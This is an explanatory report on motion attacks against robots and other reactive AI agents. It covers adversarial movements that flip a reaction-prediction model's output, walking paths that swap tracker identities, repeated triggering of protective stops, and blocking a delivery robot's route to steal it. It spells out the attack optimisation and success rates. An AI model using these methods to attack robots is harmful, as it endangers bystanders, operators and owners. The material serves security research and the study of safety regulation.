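# Attacks on AI agents by people who use their own movements to provoke harmful responses

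## What does it mean to attack a reactive agent through one's own movements?

A reactive agent is an AI system that chooses its actions based on what the people around it are doing. For example, a delivery robot steers round a pedestrian, a driverless car brakes for someone who steps off the kerb, and a humanoid robot puts out a hand when a visitor does. In a motion attack, a person deliberately uses their own movement, position or gesture to make a reactive agent respond in a way they want.

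*Adversarial Interaction Attack* (Koren, Ke and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical case in which intruders break into an agency that employs AI security guards, and the situation calls for a guard to fight. One intruder moves in a slightly altered way, and the model that selects the guard's reaction outputs a handshake instead of a punch. In the actual experiments, the researchers altered recordings of human movement on a computer and fed them to a prediction model, with no robot or intruder involved.

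A motion attack can work even when the agent interprets the scene correctly, unlike in the guard example, where the model misreads the intruder. A car that stops for a person in its path has interpreted the scene correctly, but the person may have stepped there to make it stop. The movement is an attack only if the person means to provoke the response. If someone makes the same movement innocently and gets the same wrong response, it is an accidental trigger.

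### From the sensor to the motors

A chain of steps connects the person's movement to the machine's, beginning with cameras and other sensors. A person in front of a camera controls much of what it records, including their distance from it, which side of their body faces it, and who else they block from view.

Software then reduces the recording of a moving person, often to a skeleton, which is a list of keypoints such as shoulders, elbows and knees, estimated frame by frame. *A Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Human Pose Estimation and Keypoint-Based Action Recognition* (2026) explains that one family of methods for recognising actions works from such keypoints instead of the video. The data that Koren and colleagues used represent a person as 15 joints with three coordinates each, or 45 numbers per frame. These numbers don't record what the intruder is wearing or carrying.

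If several people are in view, the agent also has to keep them apart. A tracking program gives each person an ID, predicts where each will be in the next frame, and matches new detections to predictions. Wang, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*, attacked the matching step. The usual predictor assumes that people keep moving as they were. When a walker changes speed abruptly close to someone else, the position predicted for the walker can land on the other person. Write $a$ and $b$ for the detected positions of the two people, $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ for the predicted ones, and $d$ for the mismatch between a detection and a prediction. The tracker swaps the two identities when

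$$d(a,\hat b)+d(b,\hat a) < d(a,\hat a)+d(b,\hat b),$$

that is, when the crossed pairing fits better overall than the true one.

In simulation, paths computed to cause an identity swap did so in every run against a tracker called SORT. People walking by feel, on a real terrace and in a car park, caused swaps in up to 45% of attempts, depending on the tracker. In the two settings with the 45% result, ordinary crossing paths also caused swaps in the same tracker, 14% and 20% of the time. Another tracker, StrongSORT, made no swaps in five of six real-world settings. The trackers ran on recorded footage, so no car or guard acted on a swapped identity.

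Next, the agent predicts what the person is about to do, and an attacker can try to make that prediction wrong in a way that helps the attack. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) describes a road user whose path ends in a collision while the car's model forecasts a path that avoids one. The paper offers this as a way to test forecasting models.

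The agent then chooses a response. The models of Koren and colleagues map one person's skeleton directly to the skeleton of the reaction, without a separate statement of intent. Other agents follow rules, such as stopping for a person or going around an obstacle, and an attacker who knows a rule can exploit it without deceiving the agent.

Many robots have a safety layer just before the motors. A safety filter changes a planned action that would break a safety constraint, such as a minimum distance. A protective stop halts the machine when a person comes too close. Both depend on where people are, so a person can trigger them by walking up to the robot. Doing so repeatedly amounts to denial of service, an attack that keeps a system from doing its job without taking it over. Filters can also fail. *Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that a user's ordinary task requests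 can lead a humanoid robot into states where its filter no longer prevents a collision.

No gesture reaches the motors directly. The attacker does still have a say in who is standing within reach when they turn.

An attack's success rate at one link in this chain is weak evidence of what the whole machine would do, because errors do not always pass from one link to the next. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of more than 500 papers, that weaknesses in the inner layers spread outward. But in *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians wore printed patterns meant to make a car's detector report a stop sign, and in several tests the detector did so at a high rate while the car failed to stop. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that an attack on object detection must succeed in at least 98% of 60 consecutive frames before it disturbs the tracker.

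### The attacker's goal, knowledge, means and cost

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on predictive models by whether they compromise a system's availability, integrity or privacy. Motion attacks mostly affect availability and integrity. Someone who keeps a robot from working attacks its availability. The intruder attacks the integrity of the guard's output with an adversarial example, which is an input altered, often slightly, so that a trained model gives a wrong output.

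The intruder's attack is also targeted, since it aims at one chosen response. A kick in place of a punch would also be an error, but it would be of no use to the intruder. Koren and colleagues point out that targeting is harder here than with a model that sorts pictures into categories. Such a model has a finite list of wrong answers, while a model that outputs movement can be wrong in infinitely many ways.

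A white-box attacker knows the full model, including its parameters, and can calculate which alteration works best. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. NIST also recognises gray-box attackers, who have partial knowledge of the model. A stranger in front of a robot is normally a black-box attacker, and is worse off than one working online. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST. That is few for a program that sends pictures to a cloud service, but the stranger has to approach the robot again for each query.

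An attacker can get around this by relying on transfer, which is when an attack built on one model also works against another. The attacker develops the attack on their own model and hopes that the target resembles it. This can work well, at least in simulation. The paths that Wang and colleagues computed against SORT also caused five other trackers to swap identities, in 45% to 93% of runs.

The attacker uses their body and the space around it, so the attack is limited by how the body can move. Researchers express such limits as a perturbation limit, epsilon, which is the largest change the attack may make to the input. For an image, epsilon caps the change to each pixel. Wang and colleagues set it at 0.35 metres between frames at ten frames a second, so the simulated walker could not exceed 3.5 metres a second. They also distinguish attackers who can calculate a path in real time and follow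 it exactly, such as another robot, from people who have to rely on instinct. That difference explains part of the drop from 100% in simulation to 45% at best outdoors. Some of the rest occurred because people blocked the camera's view of one another.

These attacks cost almost nothing. Colledanchise (2021), in *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots*, finds it alarming that attacks on a robot's behaviour need no knowledge of cybersecurity. But the attacker must be there in person, in view of the sensors, and an intruder whose trick fails gets punched.

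Evidence from another field suggests that real attackers choose methods that take little effort. NIST reports on a study of a commercial phishing page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 inputs that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. If attackers on the street behave similarly, stepping in the agent's way will be far more common than making a calculated shoulder movement.

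### Who gains and who pays

The most developed example is a theft that Colledanchise calls "Robot Kidnap". A domestic robot fetches medicine from a pharmacy for the person it assists. As it returns home, criminals block its path with cardboard boxes. Each time the robot plans a new route, they move the boxes to block that one, until it turns into an alley, where they steal it undisturbed.

The theft is hypothetical, but Colledanchise also staged the placing of boxes in front of a robot that used what he describes as state-of-the-art navigation tools. The robot could not do its task, and it could not detect that somebody was preventing it. This case is borderline because boxes blocked the robot, but it would meet the definition if a person stood in place of a box.

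| Possible gain | How movement would bring it about | Who bears the loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to a guarded place | A guard greets an intruder | The owner and anyone inside | Hypothetical, from Koren and colleagues |
| Travel in a seat not paid for | A ticket-checking robot stays where it is | The transport company | Hypothetical, from Koren and colleagues |
| Theft of a robot or its load | The robot reroutes round whatever blocks it | The owner, and the person waiting for the goods | Hypothetical, from Colledanchise |
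| Escape from surveillance | A walker's ID passes to a passer-by | The passer-by, now under suspicion | Wang and colleagues measured the swap; the escape is hypothetical |
| Halting a service | Someone keeps setting off a protective stop | The operator and its customers | Reasoned from how such stops work |
| Priority on the road | A car yields to whoever enters its path | Passengers and the traffic behind | Reasoned from the duty to yield |
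| Reaching a passenger | A car stays put while someone stands in front | The passenger | Reasoned from the same duty |
| Compensation after a staged collision | Someone provokes contact and then claims | The operator, its insurer, other customers | Reasoned; the car must also fail to avoid contact |

The first four rows describe robots or surveillance systems, most of which nobody has yet used for such work. People can halt a service, or get either of the two gains that come when the machine yields, without the machine misreading anything. Encounters in public will show more about how often people seek these outcomes than laboratory tests can. In nearly every row, someone other than the agent bears the loss, often someone who took no part in the encounter.

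### Hacking, spoofing, printed patterns and prompts

Most research on robot security deals with attacks that use something other than the attacker's movements. *SoK* (2026), an overview of robots built on large general-purpose AI models, covers attacks on middleware, the software that carries messages between a robot's parts. It also covers spoofing, in which an attacker injects false signals into a sensor, and altered objects, such as an umbrella whose pattern draws a tracking drone too close. Each of these attacks adds something to the system that does not belong there, whether a forged message, a signal with no real source or a pattern designed to mislead.

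In a motion attack the input is genuine, because the person really is standing there and did slow down. Encryption therefore doesn't help, and a check for tampered images finds none. Wang and colleagues make the same point about their own attack, which avoids the existing defences against altered images because it leaves the video untouched.

Some attacks combine movement with printed patterns. The attack in *Dynamic Deception* depends on the patterns on the pedestrians' T-shirts and on the pedestrians walking close together. By matching the car's speed, they keep the patterns in view for longer.

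Typed and spoken prompts reach the agent through language. *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion* (2026) describes a case in which a harmless request for a piece of code led a commercial humanoid to throw a punch, because a second, smaller model turned the first model's text into an action. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) describes something closer to an attack through movement. Short false safety warnings, spoken within the robot's hearing, made it halt although no component had malfunctioned. Filtering out words such as "stop" would end the attack but also leave bystanders unable to stop the robot in an emergency. Attacks through movement are hard to defend against for the same reason, since a robot that discounts people who walk up to it endangers everyone who does so for an ordinary reason.

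### Where existing classifications put motion attacks

Colledanchise classes these attacks as "behaviour threats", which exploit how a robot perceives and decides but leave its hardware and software intact. He distinguishes three kinds. In threats to robots, the robot is the target. In threats through robots, an attacker uses the robot to get at something else, for example by hiding a device on one that has access to a hospital. In accidental threats, a person causes dangerous behaviour without realising it. He expects accidental threats to become the most frequent, because robots will have more inexperienced users than attackers.

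A second division sorts attacks by intent and expertise into four categories, since physical attacks and programming attacks can each be intentional or unintentional. The robot kidnap is an intentional physical attack. The handshaking guard would be one too, but it fits the first division less well because the intruder deceives the robot to gain access to the building and doesn't use the robot as a tool.

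Colledanchise says the kidnap is hard to detect by algorithm because it exploits no flaw in hardware or software. He later proposes a monitor that raises an alarm if the robot has not reached its destination within a set time. The monitor would detect a delay but not whether thieves or roadworks had caused it, and the alarm might come after the robot had entered the alley.

Li and colleagues organize their 2026 survey by five layers of capability: perception, cognition, planning, action and interaction, and agentic systems (agents with memory and tools). Attacks on interaction belong to the fourth layer. The part of that layer on humans and agents covers how to hand over objects safely and how trust can be manipulated, and the hostile user it describes works through language.

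The survey covers hostile movement elsewhere too, with misleading trajectories under planning. The identity-swapping walkers of Wang and colleagues appear under perception, in a table that labels the attack "digital", although Wang and colleagues present it as physical and tested it with people on foot. The part on robot control includes adversarial policies. For motion attacks, an adversarial policy means a way of behaving, usually found by training, that makes another agent fail without touching its software or sensors.

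Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, divide the risk from hostile people into misuse of a robot's abilities and attacks on its security and privacy. Their examples are crafted instructions, poisoned training data, intercepted communications and edited camera images. Their classification has no category for a person who attacks only by moving in front of the robot.

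## How does a deliberate attack differ from an accident caused by a bystander?

Besides their intruder, Koren and colleagues describe an innocent visitor who offers a robot a handshake at an exhibition, happens to wiggle in the wrong way, and gets punched in the face. They think this is extremely unlikely because movement data are so complex in space and time. But an attacker could learn the same wiggle and perform it on purpose. The two people would look the same on camera, but the visitor's wiggle was part of ordinary behaviour, while the attacker chose it for its effect. This difference affects how likely the harm is and which tests can find it.

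### Average risk and worst case

Write $m$ for a movement and $h(m)$ for the probability that the agent responds to it harmfully. Bystanders make some movements often and others almost never. Call this distribution of ordinary movements $P$. The risk of an accident in one encounter is the average of $h$ over $P$:

$$r_{\text{accident}}=\mathbb{E}_{m\sim P}\,[h(m)].$$

An attacker looks for the most harmful movement in the set $F$ of movements that a body can perform in that place:

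$$r_{\text{attack}}=\max_{m\in F} h(m).$$

The average can be tiny even when the maximum is large, because a movement that almost nobody makes adds almost nothing to it. The maximum is the most an attacker can achieve in one try, and real attackers will usually settle for a movement that works well enough.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose an accidental trigger occurs once in every 10 million encounters. Over 10 million encounters the operator should expect one such event, and has a 37% chance of seeing none. Now suppose an attacker knows a movement that works one time in five. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

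$$1-(1-p)^n = 1-0.8^{20}\approx 0.988.$$

So 20 tries give the attacker a 98.8% chance, against a robot that harms a bystander once in 10 million encounters.

This advantage comes entirely from knowing the trigger. Someone trying ordinary movements at random would need 10 million tries on average to find it. Transfer lets an attacker do that search before meeting the robot.

The formula assumes that the tries are independent, which won't always be true. If the trigger works every time on one robot in five and never on the rest, 20 tries on one robot still give only a 20% chance, and the attacker would do better to try once on each of 20 robots. The attacker also has to be able to fail without serious consequences. An intruder facing a guard may get a single try, whereas a person who bothers a delivery robot can keep trying for hours. But attackers can also drop the movements that do nothing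 and refine the ones that nearly work, so their success rate may rise with practice.

An operator with a good accident record can be fairly confident that no common movement reliably causes harm, because people who stop short or run towards the robot will have turned up in the data many times. But the record doesn't rule out a harmful movement that people rarely make. Suppose that every accident in the example came from the attacker's trigger, which works one time in five. Bystanders must then be making that movement in one encounter out of 2 million. The record is even compatible with a movement that works every time, if people make it only once in 10 million encounters.

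More data doesn't remove this problem. After $n$ encounters without an accident, the operator can be 95% confident that the accident rate is below about $3/n$, so 30 million such encounters would support a rate under one in 10 million. They would also show that any remaining trigger is even rarer among bystanders, but the trigger would work just as well for someone who knows it.

Accident records also leave out most denial of service. If someone steps in front of a delivery robot forty times and it stops each time, nobody is hurt and the log shows forty correct stops. Conclusions drawn from these records also hold only while people keep behaving the same way. Once a video of a trigger spreads, a movement that used to be rare may become common.

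### Harm, fault, intent and testing

In an accident, the person who moves is often the one harmed, as the exhibition visitor is, while in a motion attack the harm usually falls on somebody else. Colledanchise imagines a police drone that sees a woman firing a rifle at a man and stops her with a Taser, when she is in fact playing airsoft, a game with toy guns. He classes this as an unintentional physical "attack", although she was not thinking about the drone. He also points out that people make the same error, citing a case in Sweden in which police officers shot dead a disabled man carrying a toy gun.

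People tend to blame the manufacturer or the operator for an accident, since the bystander did nothing unusual. If the act was a deliberate attack, the attacker is the obvious culprit, and prosecutors may be able to charge them. The manufacturer may still share the blame if the attack was easy to foresee.

Intent is hard to prove from the movement alone. In the two settings where Wang and colleagues' walkers caused identity swaps most often, they succeeded in 45% of attempts, while innocent crossings caused swaps 14% and 20% of the time. Suppose one walker in 1,000 is an attacker. After one swap, the chance that the walker meant to cause it is only between about 1 in 450 and 1 in 300. After five swaps in five independent crossings, the chance that the walker is an attacker rises to between 5% and 26%. Investigators would learn more from the circumstances, such as whether the person came back,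 changed the movement after a failure, stood to gain, or had practised on a similar model.

Accidents and attacks also require different tests. To measure the risk of accidents, a manufacturer needs to count failures across a representative sample of people. To look for attacks, it needs a person or program to search for movements that trigger failures, and no number of ordinary encounters can replace that search. The search can show that a trigger exists but can't rule one out, because the searchers may have looked in the wrong place.

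### Between accident and malice

Sinha and colleagues describe robot misuse as a spectrum. At one end is "negligent boundary-pushing", in which a user who means no harm checks whether the robot will comply with a mildly unsafe request. At the other end, an attacker tries to cause a specific kind of damage. Between the two, everyday users come across unsafe behaviour that the designers did not anticipate.

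The spectrum concerns instructions, but it also applies to movement. A teenager who jumps in front of a delivery robot to see what it will do may not want to hurt anyone, but still does what an attacker does: try things, watch the response and repeat whatever worked. When many curious people do this, they are in effect searching for triggers. An operator estimating risk should therefore count them with the attackers, even though a court probably would not.

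The opposite combination also occurs, in which a person who isn't searching for anything moves naturally and the robot can't cope. *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) studies this with a simulated robot arm that scratches an itch. A person sits in a chair with the robot mounted on the seat, and only the person knows where on their arm the itch is. The robot is rewarded for scratching the right spot and penalised for touching the person anywhere else. The researchers trained a simulated person and a robot together, froze the person's behaviour, and then trained a robot to assist that person. This robot succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

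They then trained replacements for the simulated person. These were adversarial policies, which tried to make the robot fail while still moving much as the original person did. Each replacement maximises

$$-R(\pi_R,\pi'_H)-\lambda\,D(\pi'_H\,\|\,\pi_H),$$

where $R$ is the reward that the robot $\pi_R$ earns with the replacement $\pi'_H$, and $D$ measures how far the replacement's behaviour departs from that of the original person, $\pi_H$. The weight $\lambda$ sets the price of moving strangely. At $\lambda=0$ the replacement does whatever defeats the robot, and as $\lambda$ grows it comes to behave like the original.

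The method, called RIGID, trains replacements at many values of $\lambda$ and scores each one on how badly the robot does and how natural the replacement is. Naturalness is how often a second network, trained to tell replacements from the original, misclassifies the replacement as the original. The natural-adversarial frontier consists of the replacements that no other replacement beats on both scores.

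Accidents and attacks fall on one scale, from natural movements to odd ones. Ordinary users stay near the natural end. An attacker who doesn't care about looking odd can go to the odd end, but one who wants to pass for a bystander has a reason to stay in the middle.

The researchers found many cases, with naturalness scores between 0.4 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, in which the robot failed a person who moved plausibly by the standards of the simulation. The same robot almost never failed the person it had trained with.

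Real people also took the seat in virtual reality, with two versions of the robot. Eight novices used the robots normally, and one expert, a member of the research team, tried to make them collide. RIGID had found behaviour that scored better on both measures than anything the novices or the expert produced. The expert reported that one robot was easier to break because extending an arm sent it into an unstable rotation. RIGID had also rated that robot as less robust. Fifteen novices then compared RIGID's movements with users' movements that had similar naturalness scores, and saw no large difference in how closely they resembled the original person's.

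Eight novices and one expert are too few to establish the researchers' suggestion that the frontier encloses every failure. The researchers also acknowledge that "natural" here means close to how a simulated person moves, and real patients may move quite differently. The network that scores naturalness has no memory, so the search mostly finds troublesome positions and can miss troublesome timing.

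The researchers then compared four ways of training the robot. They summarised each frontier by the area under it. A smaller area means a more robust robot.

| Training of the robot | Area under the frontier | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.630 | 100% |
| With randomly varied simulated people | 0.584 | 83% |
| PALM, which learns from a range of simulated people | 0.668 | 95% |
| Standard, then more training on RIGID's failures | 0.473 | 100% |

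The paper's text describes the existing robustness methods as an improvement over standard training, but PALM's area is larger. Training with randomly varied people improved the worst case but lowered success by 17 percentage points. A robot can evidently become harder to defeat while becoming less useful to ordinary people. The last robot did best on both measures, but it was trained on failures found by RIGID and then tested with RIGID, so its lead may shrink against people who move in other ways.

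He and colleagues are less concerned about purely adversarial people, because they consider such people unlikely in practice. That assumption seems fair for a robot that scratches itches, since people who make it fail don't get their itch relieved, but it would be a poor one for a robot security guard.

### How safety standards and EU law draw the line

Rules for machines mostly depend on whether the manufacturer could have foreseen what people would do. In ELOT's *prEN ISO 12100*, a draft of the general standard for assessing machine risks, the part on identifying hazards has a clause on "unintended behaviour of the operator or reasonably foreseeable misuse of the machine". The standard is still being revised. DIN's *ISO/DIS 12100 Safety of machinery* (2026) lists a July 2026 draft that was open for comment until 14 September. CEN-CENELEC's *Revision of EN ISO 12100 ‘Safety of Machinery’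 Reaches Critical Stage* describes a dispute over "tolerable risk", a concept that is common internationally but that EU machinery law does not recognise.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use "in a way not intended in the instructions for use" that "may result from readily predictable human behaviour". Manufacturers must plan for such misuse and design the machine to prevent abnormal use that would create a risk. Since the definition doesn't mention motive, it could cover a teenager who jumps in front of a robot. But it applies only to "use", and someone who merely walks up to a machine may not be using it.

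The regulation covers malice and human error in separate items of the same list. Where the circumstances and risks call for it, control systems must withstand outside influences, "including reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". Reasonably foreseeable human errors during operation must not lead to hazardous situations either. Accidents and attacks therefore face much the same test, which is whether they were reasonably foreseeable. A manufacturer would find it harder to call a trigger unforeseeable once researchers had published it.

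That wording does not limit the duty to hacking, though the Swedish research institute RISE discusses it as a cybersecurity matter in *The regulation of machinery products increases focus on cybersecurity*, and several of the European Union's more detailed requirements for machines concern software. For example, a machine must collect evidence of interventions in its software, but a gesture leaves no such evidence. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also be able to record data on the decisions of their software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for a year. These records would help investigators more, because they could show whether someone had provoked the same response before.

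One clause mentions deliberate and accidental triggering together. If a machine has to run with a guard removed or a protective device disabled, its mode selector must prevent hazardous functions from being triggered "by voluntary or involuntary action" on the sensors. If that isn't possible, the selector must activate other protective measures.

The regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health. The duty to withstand malicious attempts therefore suits an attacker who provokes a robot into hitting someone, but is a poor fit for one who only keeps a robot standing still. The regulation also protects the attacker, because anybody in the danger zone counts as an "exposed person", regardless of intent.

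Risk combines the probability of an injury with its severity. A manufacturer who takes the probability from accident records will underestimate the risk from a movement that an attacker can repeat. It would be better to estimate separately how likely people are to try the movement and how often it provokes a harmful response.

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, Directive 2006/42/EC remains in force. The regulation does not cover driverless cars, because it excludes motor vehicles that come under the EU's vehicle-approval rules. It also excludes machines specially designed for the military or the police.

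The EU AI Act adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page separates resilience to errors, inconsistencies and faults from protection against cyber-attacks. Under paragraph 5, these systems must withstand unauthorised third parties who exploit a vulnerability to change how a system is used, what it outputs or how well it works. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

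A calculated shoulder movement is an input designed to cause a mistake, but if a bystander caused the same mistake by moving innocently, the duty on errors would apply more naturally. A person who stands in front of a robot to make it stop is harder to classify, because the model makes no mistake. Whether Article 15 covers that case depends on whether a rule to stop for people counts as a vulnerability, and perhaps on whether a passer-by on a public pavement is an "unauthorised" third party.

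These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. It also removed machinery from the products to which Article 15 applies directly. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For robots covered by the Machinery Regulation, the duty concerning malicious third parties will therefore apply first, from January 2027, and explicit requirements on adversarial examples may follow up to a year and a half later.

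## Can slight changes in a person's movement make an agent choose the wrong reaction?

Slight changes to recorded movements can make a model predict the wrong reaction. Koren and colleagues altered recordings of people shaking hands, punching or walking up to one another, and got two prediction models to output reactions the researchers had chosen in advance. They present their method, the Adversarial Interaction Attack, as the first that can replace a model's entire output sequence with a chosen one. An earlier attack on brain-computer interfaces could push a model's output at least a set distance from its natural value, but could not choose the new value.

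The changes may not have been slight. Koren and colleagues report them as a percentage of the dataset's depth range, but they look much larger in centimetres.

### Predicting one skeleton from another

The recordings come from the SBU Kinect Interaction Dataset, which Yun, Honorio and colleagues describe in *Two-person Interaction Detection Using Body-Pose Features and Multiple Instance Learning*. They filmed seven participants in 21 pairings with a Microsoft Kinect, a camera that also measures depth. Each pair performed eight interactions: approaching, departing, pushing, kicking, punching, hugging, shaking hands and exchanging objects. This gave about 300 recordings at 15 frames a second.

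Koren and colleagues split every recording into an actor, who does something, and a reactor, who responds. At each frame $t$, the model takes all of the actor's skeletons so far, $x_1$ to $x_t$, and outputs a skeleton for the reactor:

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_t)=y_t.$$

A robot that moved its limbs to match these skeletons would be reacting to the actor. The model never gives the action a label such as "handshake", so there would be no label for anyone to check.

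Koren and colleagues tested two models. The TCN (temporal convolutional network) runs filters over the frames it has received so far. DeepGRU is a recurrent network, which carries a running summary from one frame to the next. Both came from work on recognising actions, and the researchers changed the output layers to produce joint coordinates instead of labels. Because they had little data, they used each recording twice, once with each person as the actor.

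### How the attack finds the altered movement

Suppose the attacker has a recording $X$ of the actor and wants a particular reaction $Y'$, such as a punch. The attack looks for an altered recording $X'$ that solves

$$\min_{X'}\sum_t\|x'_t-x_t\|_\infty \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_t\|f(x'_1,\dots,x'_t)-y'_t\|_2<\kappa.$$

The sum on the left adds up the largest change to any single coordinate in each frame of the recording. The condition on the right requires the total distance between the predicted reaction and the one the attacker wants to stay below a tolerance, $\kappa$. A punch can be recognisable without matching the target exactly, so the tolerance allows some difference between them.

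In practice Koren and colleagues fix the perturbation limit, epsilon, and minimise a loss, which is a number that falls as the attack gets closer to its aims:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}=\mathcal L_{\text{spatial}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{temporal}},\qquad \lambda=0.1.$$

The spatial term pulls the predicted reaction towards the target. Koren and colleagues draw a sphere of radius $\eta=\kappa/T$ around the target pose in each of the $T$ frames, and measure the distance from the predicted pose to that sphere. This is the same as

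$$\mathcal L_{\text{spatial}}=\sum_t\Bigl|\,\|f(x'_1,\dots,x'_t)-y'_t\|_2-\eta\,\Bigr|.$$

As printed, the term reaches zero when every predicted pose is exactly $\eta$ away from its target, which is the limit of what counts as success. It therefore penalises a reaction that comes closer to the target.

The temporal term is there to keep the altered movement natural, so that joints don't teleport between frames:

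$$\mathcal L_{\text{temporal}}=\sum_t\bigl(\|x'_t-x'_{t-1}\|_2+\|x'_t-x'_{t+1}\|_2\bigr).$$

The term adds up the distances between neighbouring frames without squaring them, so it penalises one big jump as much as small steps covering the same distance in a straight line. It does discourage jitter, where a joint jumps forward and back again. Koren and colleagues show one movement altered with and without the term. The version with it looks smoother, and its larger changes of posture follow smaller ones in the same direction.

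The search itself uses projected gradient descent, a standard method for building adversarial examples. It starts from the original recording and repeats this step:

$$X'_{m+1}=\Pi_{X,\epsilon}\Bigl(X'_m-\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_{X'_m}\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}\bigr)\Bigr).$$

The gradient $\nabla$ shows, for every coordinate in the recording, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. The attack keeps only the sign and moves each coordinate by a fixed amount, $\alpha=0.03$, in the direction that lowers the loss. If this puts a coordinate more than epsilon from its original value, the projection $\Pi$ moves it back to that limit. With epsilon at 0.225, a coordinate that moves in the same direction every time reaches the limit on the eighth step. The attack runs for 400 steps, which leaves plenty of steps for adjusting the joints to one another.

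This is a white-box attack because computing the gradient requires the model's parameters. Anyone repeating the experiment would also have to guess a few details, because the description of the settings mentions a different update rule, Adam, alongside the one above, and states that the attack maximises the loss, whereas the method section minimises it.

Koren and colleagues limited the attack to the depth coordinate of each joint, which made the changes easier to plot. They point out that this limit makes the attack harder, since an attacker who could also move joints up, down or sideways would have more options.

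### Deciding when a reaction counts as a punch

Distance in joint coordinates isn't enough to tell whether a reaction looks like a punch, because people differ in height, handedness and the direction they face. Koren and colleagues therefore set the tolerance, $\kappa$, with what they call an informal survey. They showed 82 computer science staff and students predicted reactions for five of the eight targets, with six versions per target made with increasing values of epsilon. The judges picked the first version they thought performed the target reaction, and the distance for the most popular choice was used as $\kappa$.

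| Target reaction | Most popular epsilon | Judges who chose it | Judges who needed a larger change | Answers recorded | Tolerance $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaking hands | 0.225 | 44 | 29 | 78 | 79.52 |
| Punching | 0.075 | 58 | 24 | 82 | 52.04 |
| Kicking | 0.15 | 71 | 8 | 82 | 93.17 |
| Departing | 0.225 | 26 | 23 | 56 | 71.77 |
| Pushing | 0.375 | 49 | 5 | 79 | 22.77 |

The thresholds for kicking and punching look reasonably reliable, but the one for departing does not, because the table accounts for only 56 of the 82 judges. If the other 26 saw no departure in any of the six versions, then 49 of the 82 did not see one in the version that set the threshold. For the handshake, the reaction the hypothetical intruder needs, 29 of 78 judges needed a larger change before they saw one. The judges also knew which reaction to look for, which probably made it easier to see.

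The tolerances vary by a factor of four. Judges accepted a kick at distances up to 93 but a push only up to 23, perhaps because an imprecise push looks like another action. Yun and colleagues name pushing and punching as a pair that is easy to confuse. No judge rated approaching, hugging or exchanging objects, so Koren and colleagues used the average of the five tolerances, about 64, for these actions. Because the five differ so much, the average could be far too strict or far too generous for a hug.

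### How often the attack worked

In the white-box tests, the attack changed almost every DeepGRU output to any of the eight target reactions once epsilon reached 0.225 to 0.3. The TCN required a higher epsilon, 0.375 to 0.45, for a similar result. Koren and colleagues report 100% success on almost all targets for both models.

They also tested whether altered movements made for one model would fool the other. Movements made for the TCN fooled DeepGRU more than 80% of the time for almost all targets, with epsilon at 0.375 to 0.45. Movements made for DeepGRU fooled the TCN only about 30% of the time, and a larger epsilon didn't raise that rate.

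Koren and colleagues suspect that the TCN's convolutional layers build higher-level features that an attack made for DeepGRU doesn't account for. A simpler possible explanation for the 80% is that attacks made for DeepGRU already succeed at about 0.3, so at 0.45 even an attack that fits it less well could succeed. Two models are too few to tell which explanation is right, and both were trained on the same recordings. An outsider who practises on a model they built themselves wouldn't normally have the robot's training data.

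The 30% is hard to interpret because the researchers aimed every test recording at all eight targets, so some recordings needed little or no change. For example, someone who offers a handshake should get a handshake without any attack. With a tolerance as loose as the one for kicking, some natural reactions might also count as successes. If the success rate stays flat as the attack gets stronger, part of it may not be due to the attack. A success rate for unaltered recordings would settle this, but the paper's text doesn't give one.

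### The visitor, the intruder and the passenger

Koren and colleagues illustrate the danger with three altered recordings, each with a story. In one, an exhibition visitor wiggles by accident, and the agent responds to a handshake with a punch. The survey gives some reason to take this case seriously. Punching needed the smallest change of the five targets, and 58 of 82 judges already saw a punch at the lowest epsilon they were shown. However, the attack computed that change joint by joint and frame by frame. The researchers report no test with random wiggles of the same size, which would be needed to estimate how often a visitor might produce the pattern by chance.

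In the other two stories, the human wins. The SBU recordings are a poor match for the one about the intruder and the guard. In their punching scenes, one person punches and the other gets hit, so the model can predict a punch from the reactor only when the actor is the one being hit. The altered recording therefore probably shows a person being hit rather than an intruder attacking, and the model now predicts a handshake in response. The model is just as vulnerable, but the dataset contains little that would teach a guard when to fight.

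In the third story, a passenger who hasn't paid for a first-class seat makes the ticket-checking robot stay where it is instead of approaching. Koren and colleagues add that a passenger might even make it walk away. Only one person moves in the approaching scenes, so the passenger is probably standing still. If so, no larger movement would mask the added wiggle, and a human colleague of the robot might well notice it.

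These are single examples, chosen to show what the attack can do. The success rates above are averages over targets, and the paper gives no separate rate for turning punches into handshakes.

### The changes in centimetres

Koren and colleagues describe the changes as small, between 2% and 5% of the natural input. Depth values in the dataset run from 0 to 7.8125, so their epsilon values of 0.225 and 0.45 are 2.9% and 5.8% of that range, slightly higher than the percentages they state.

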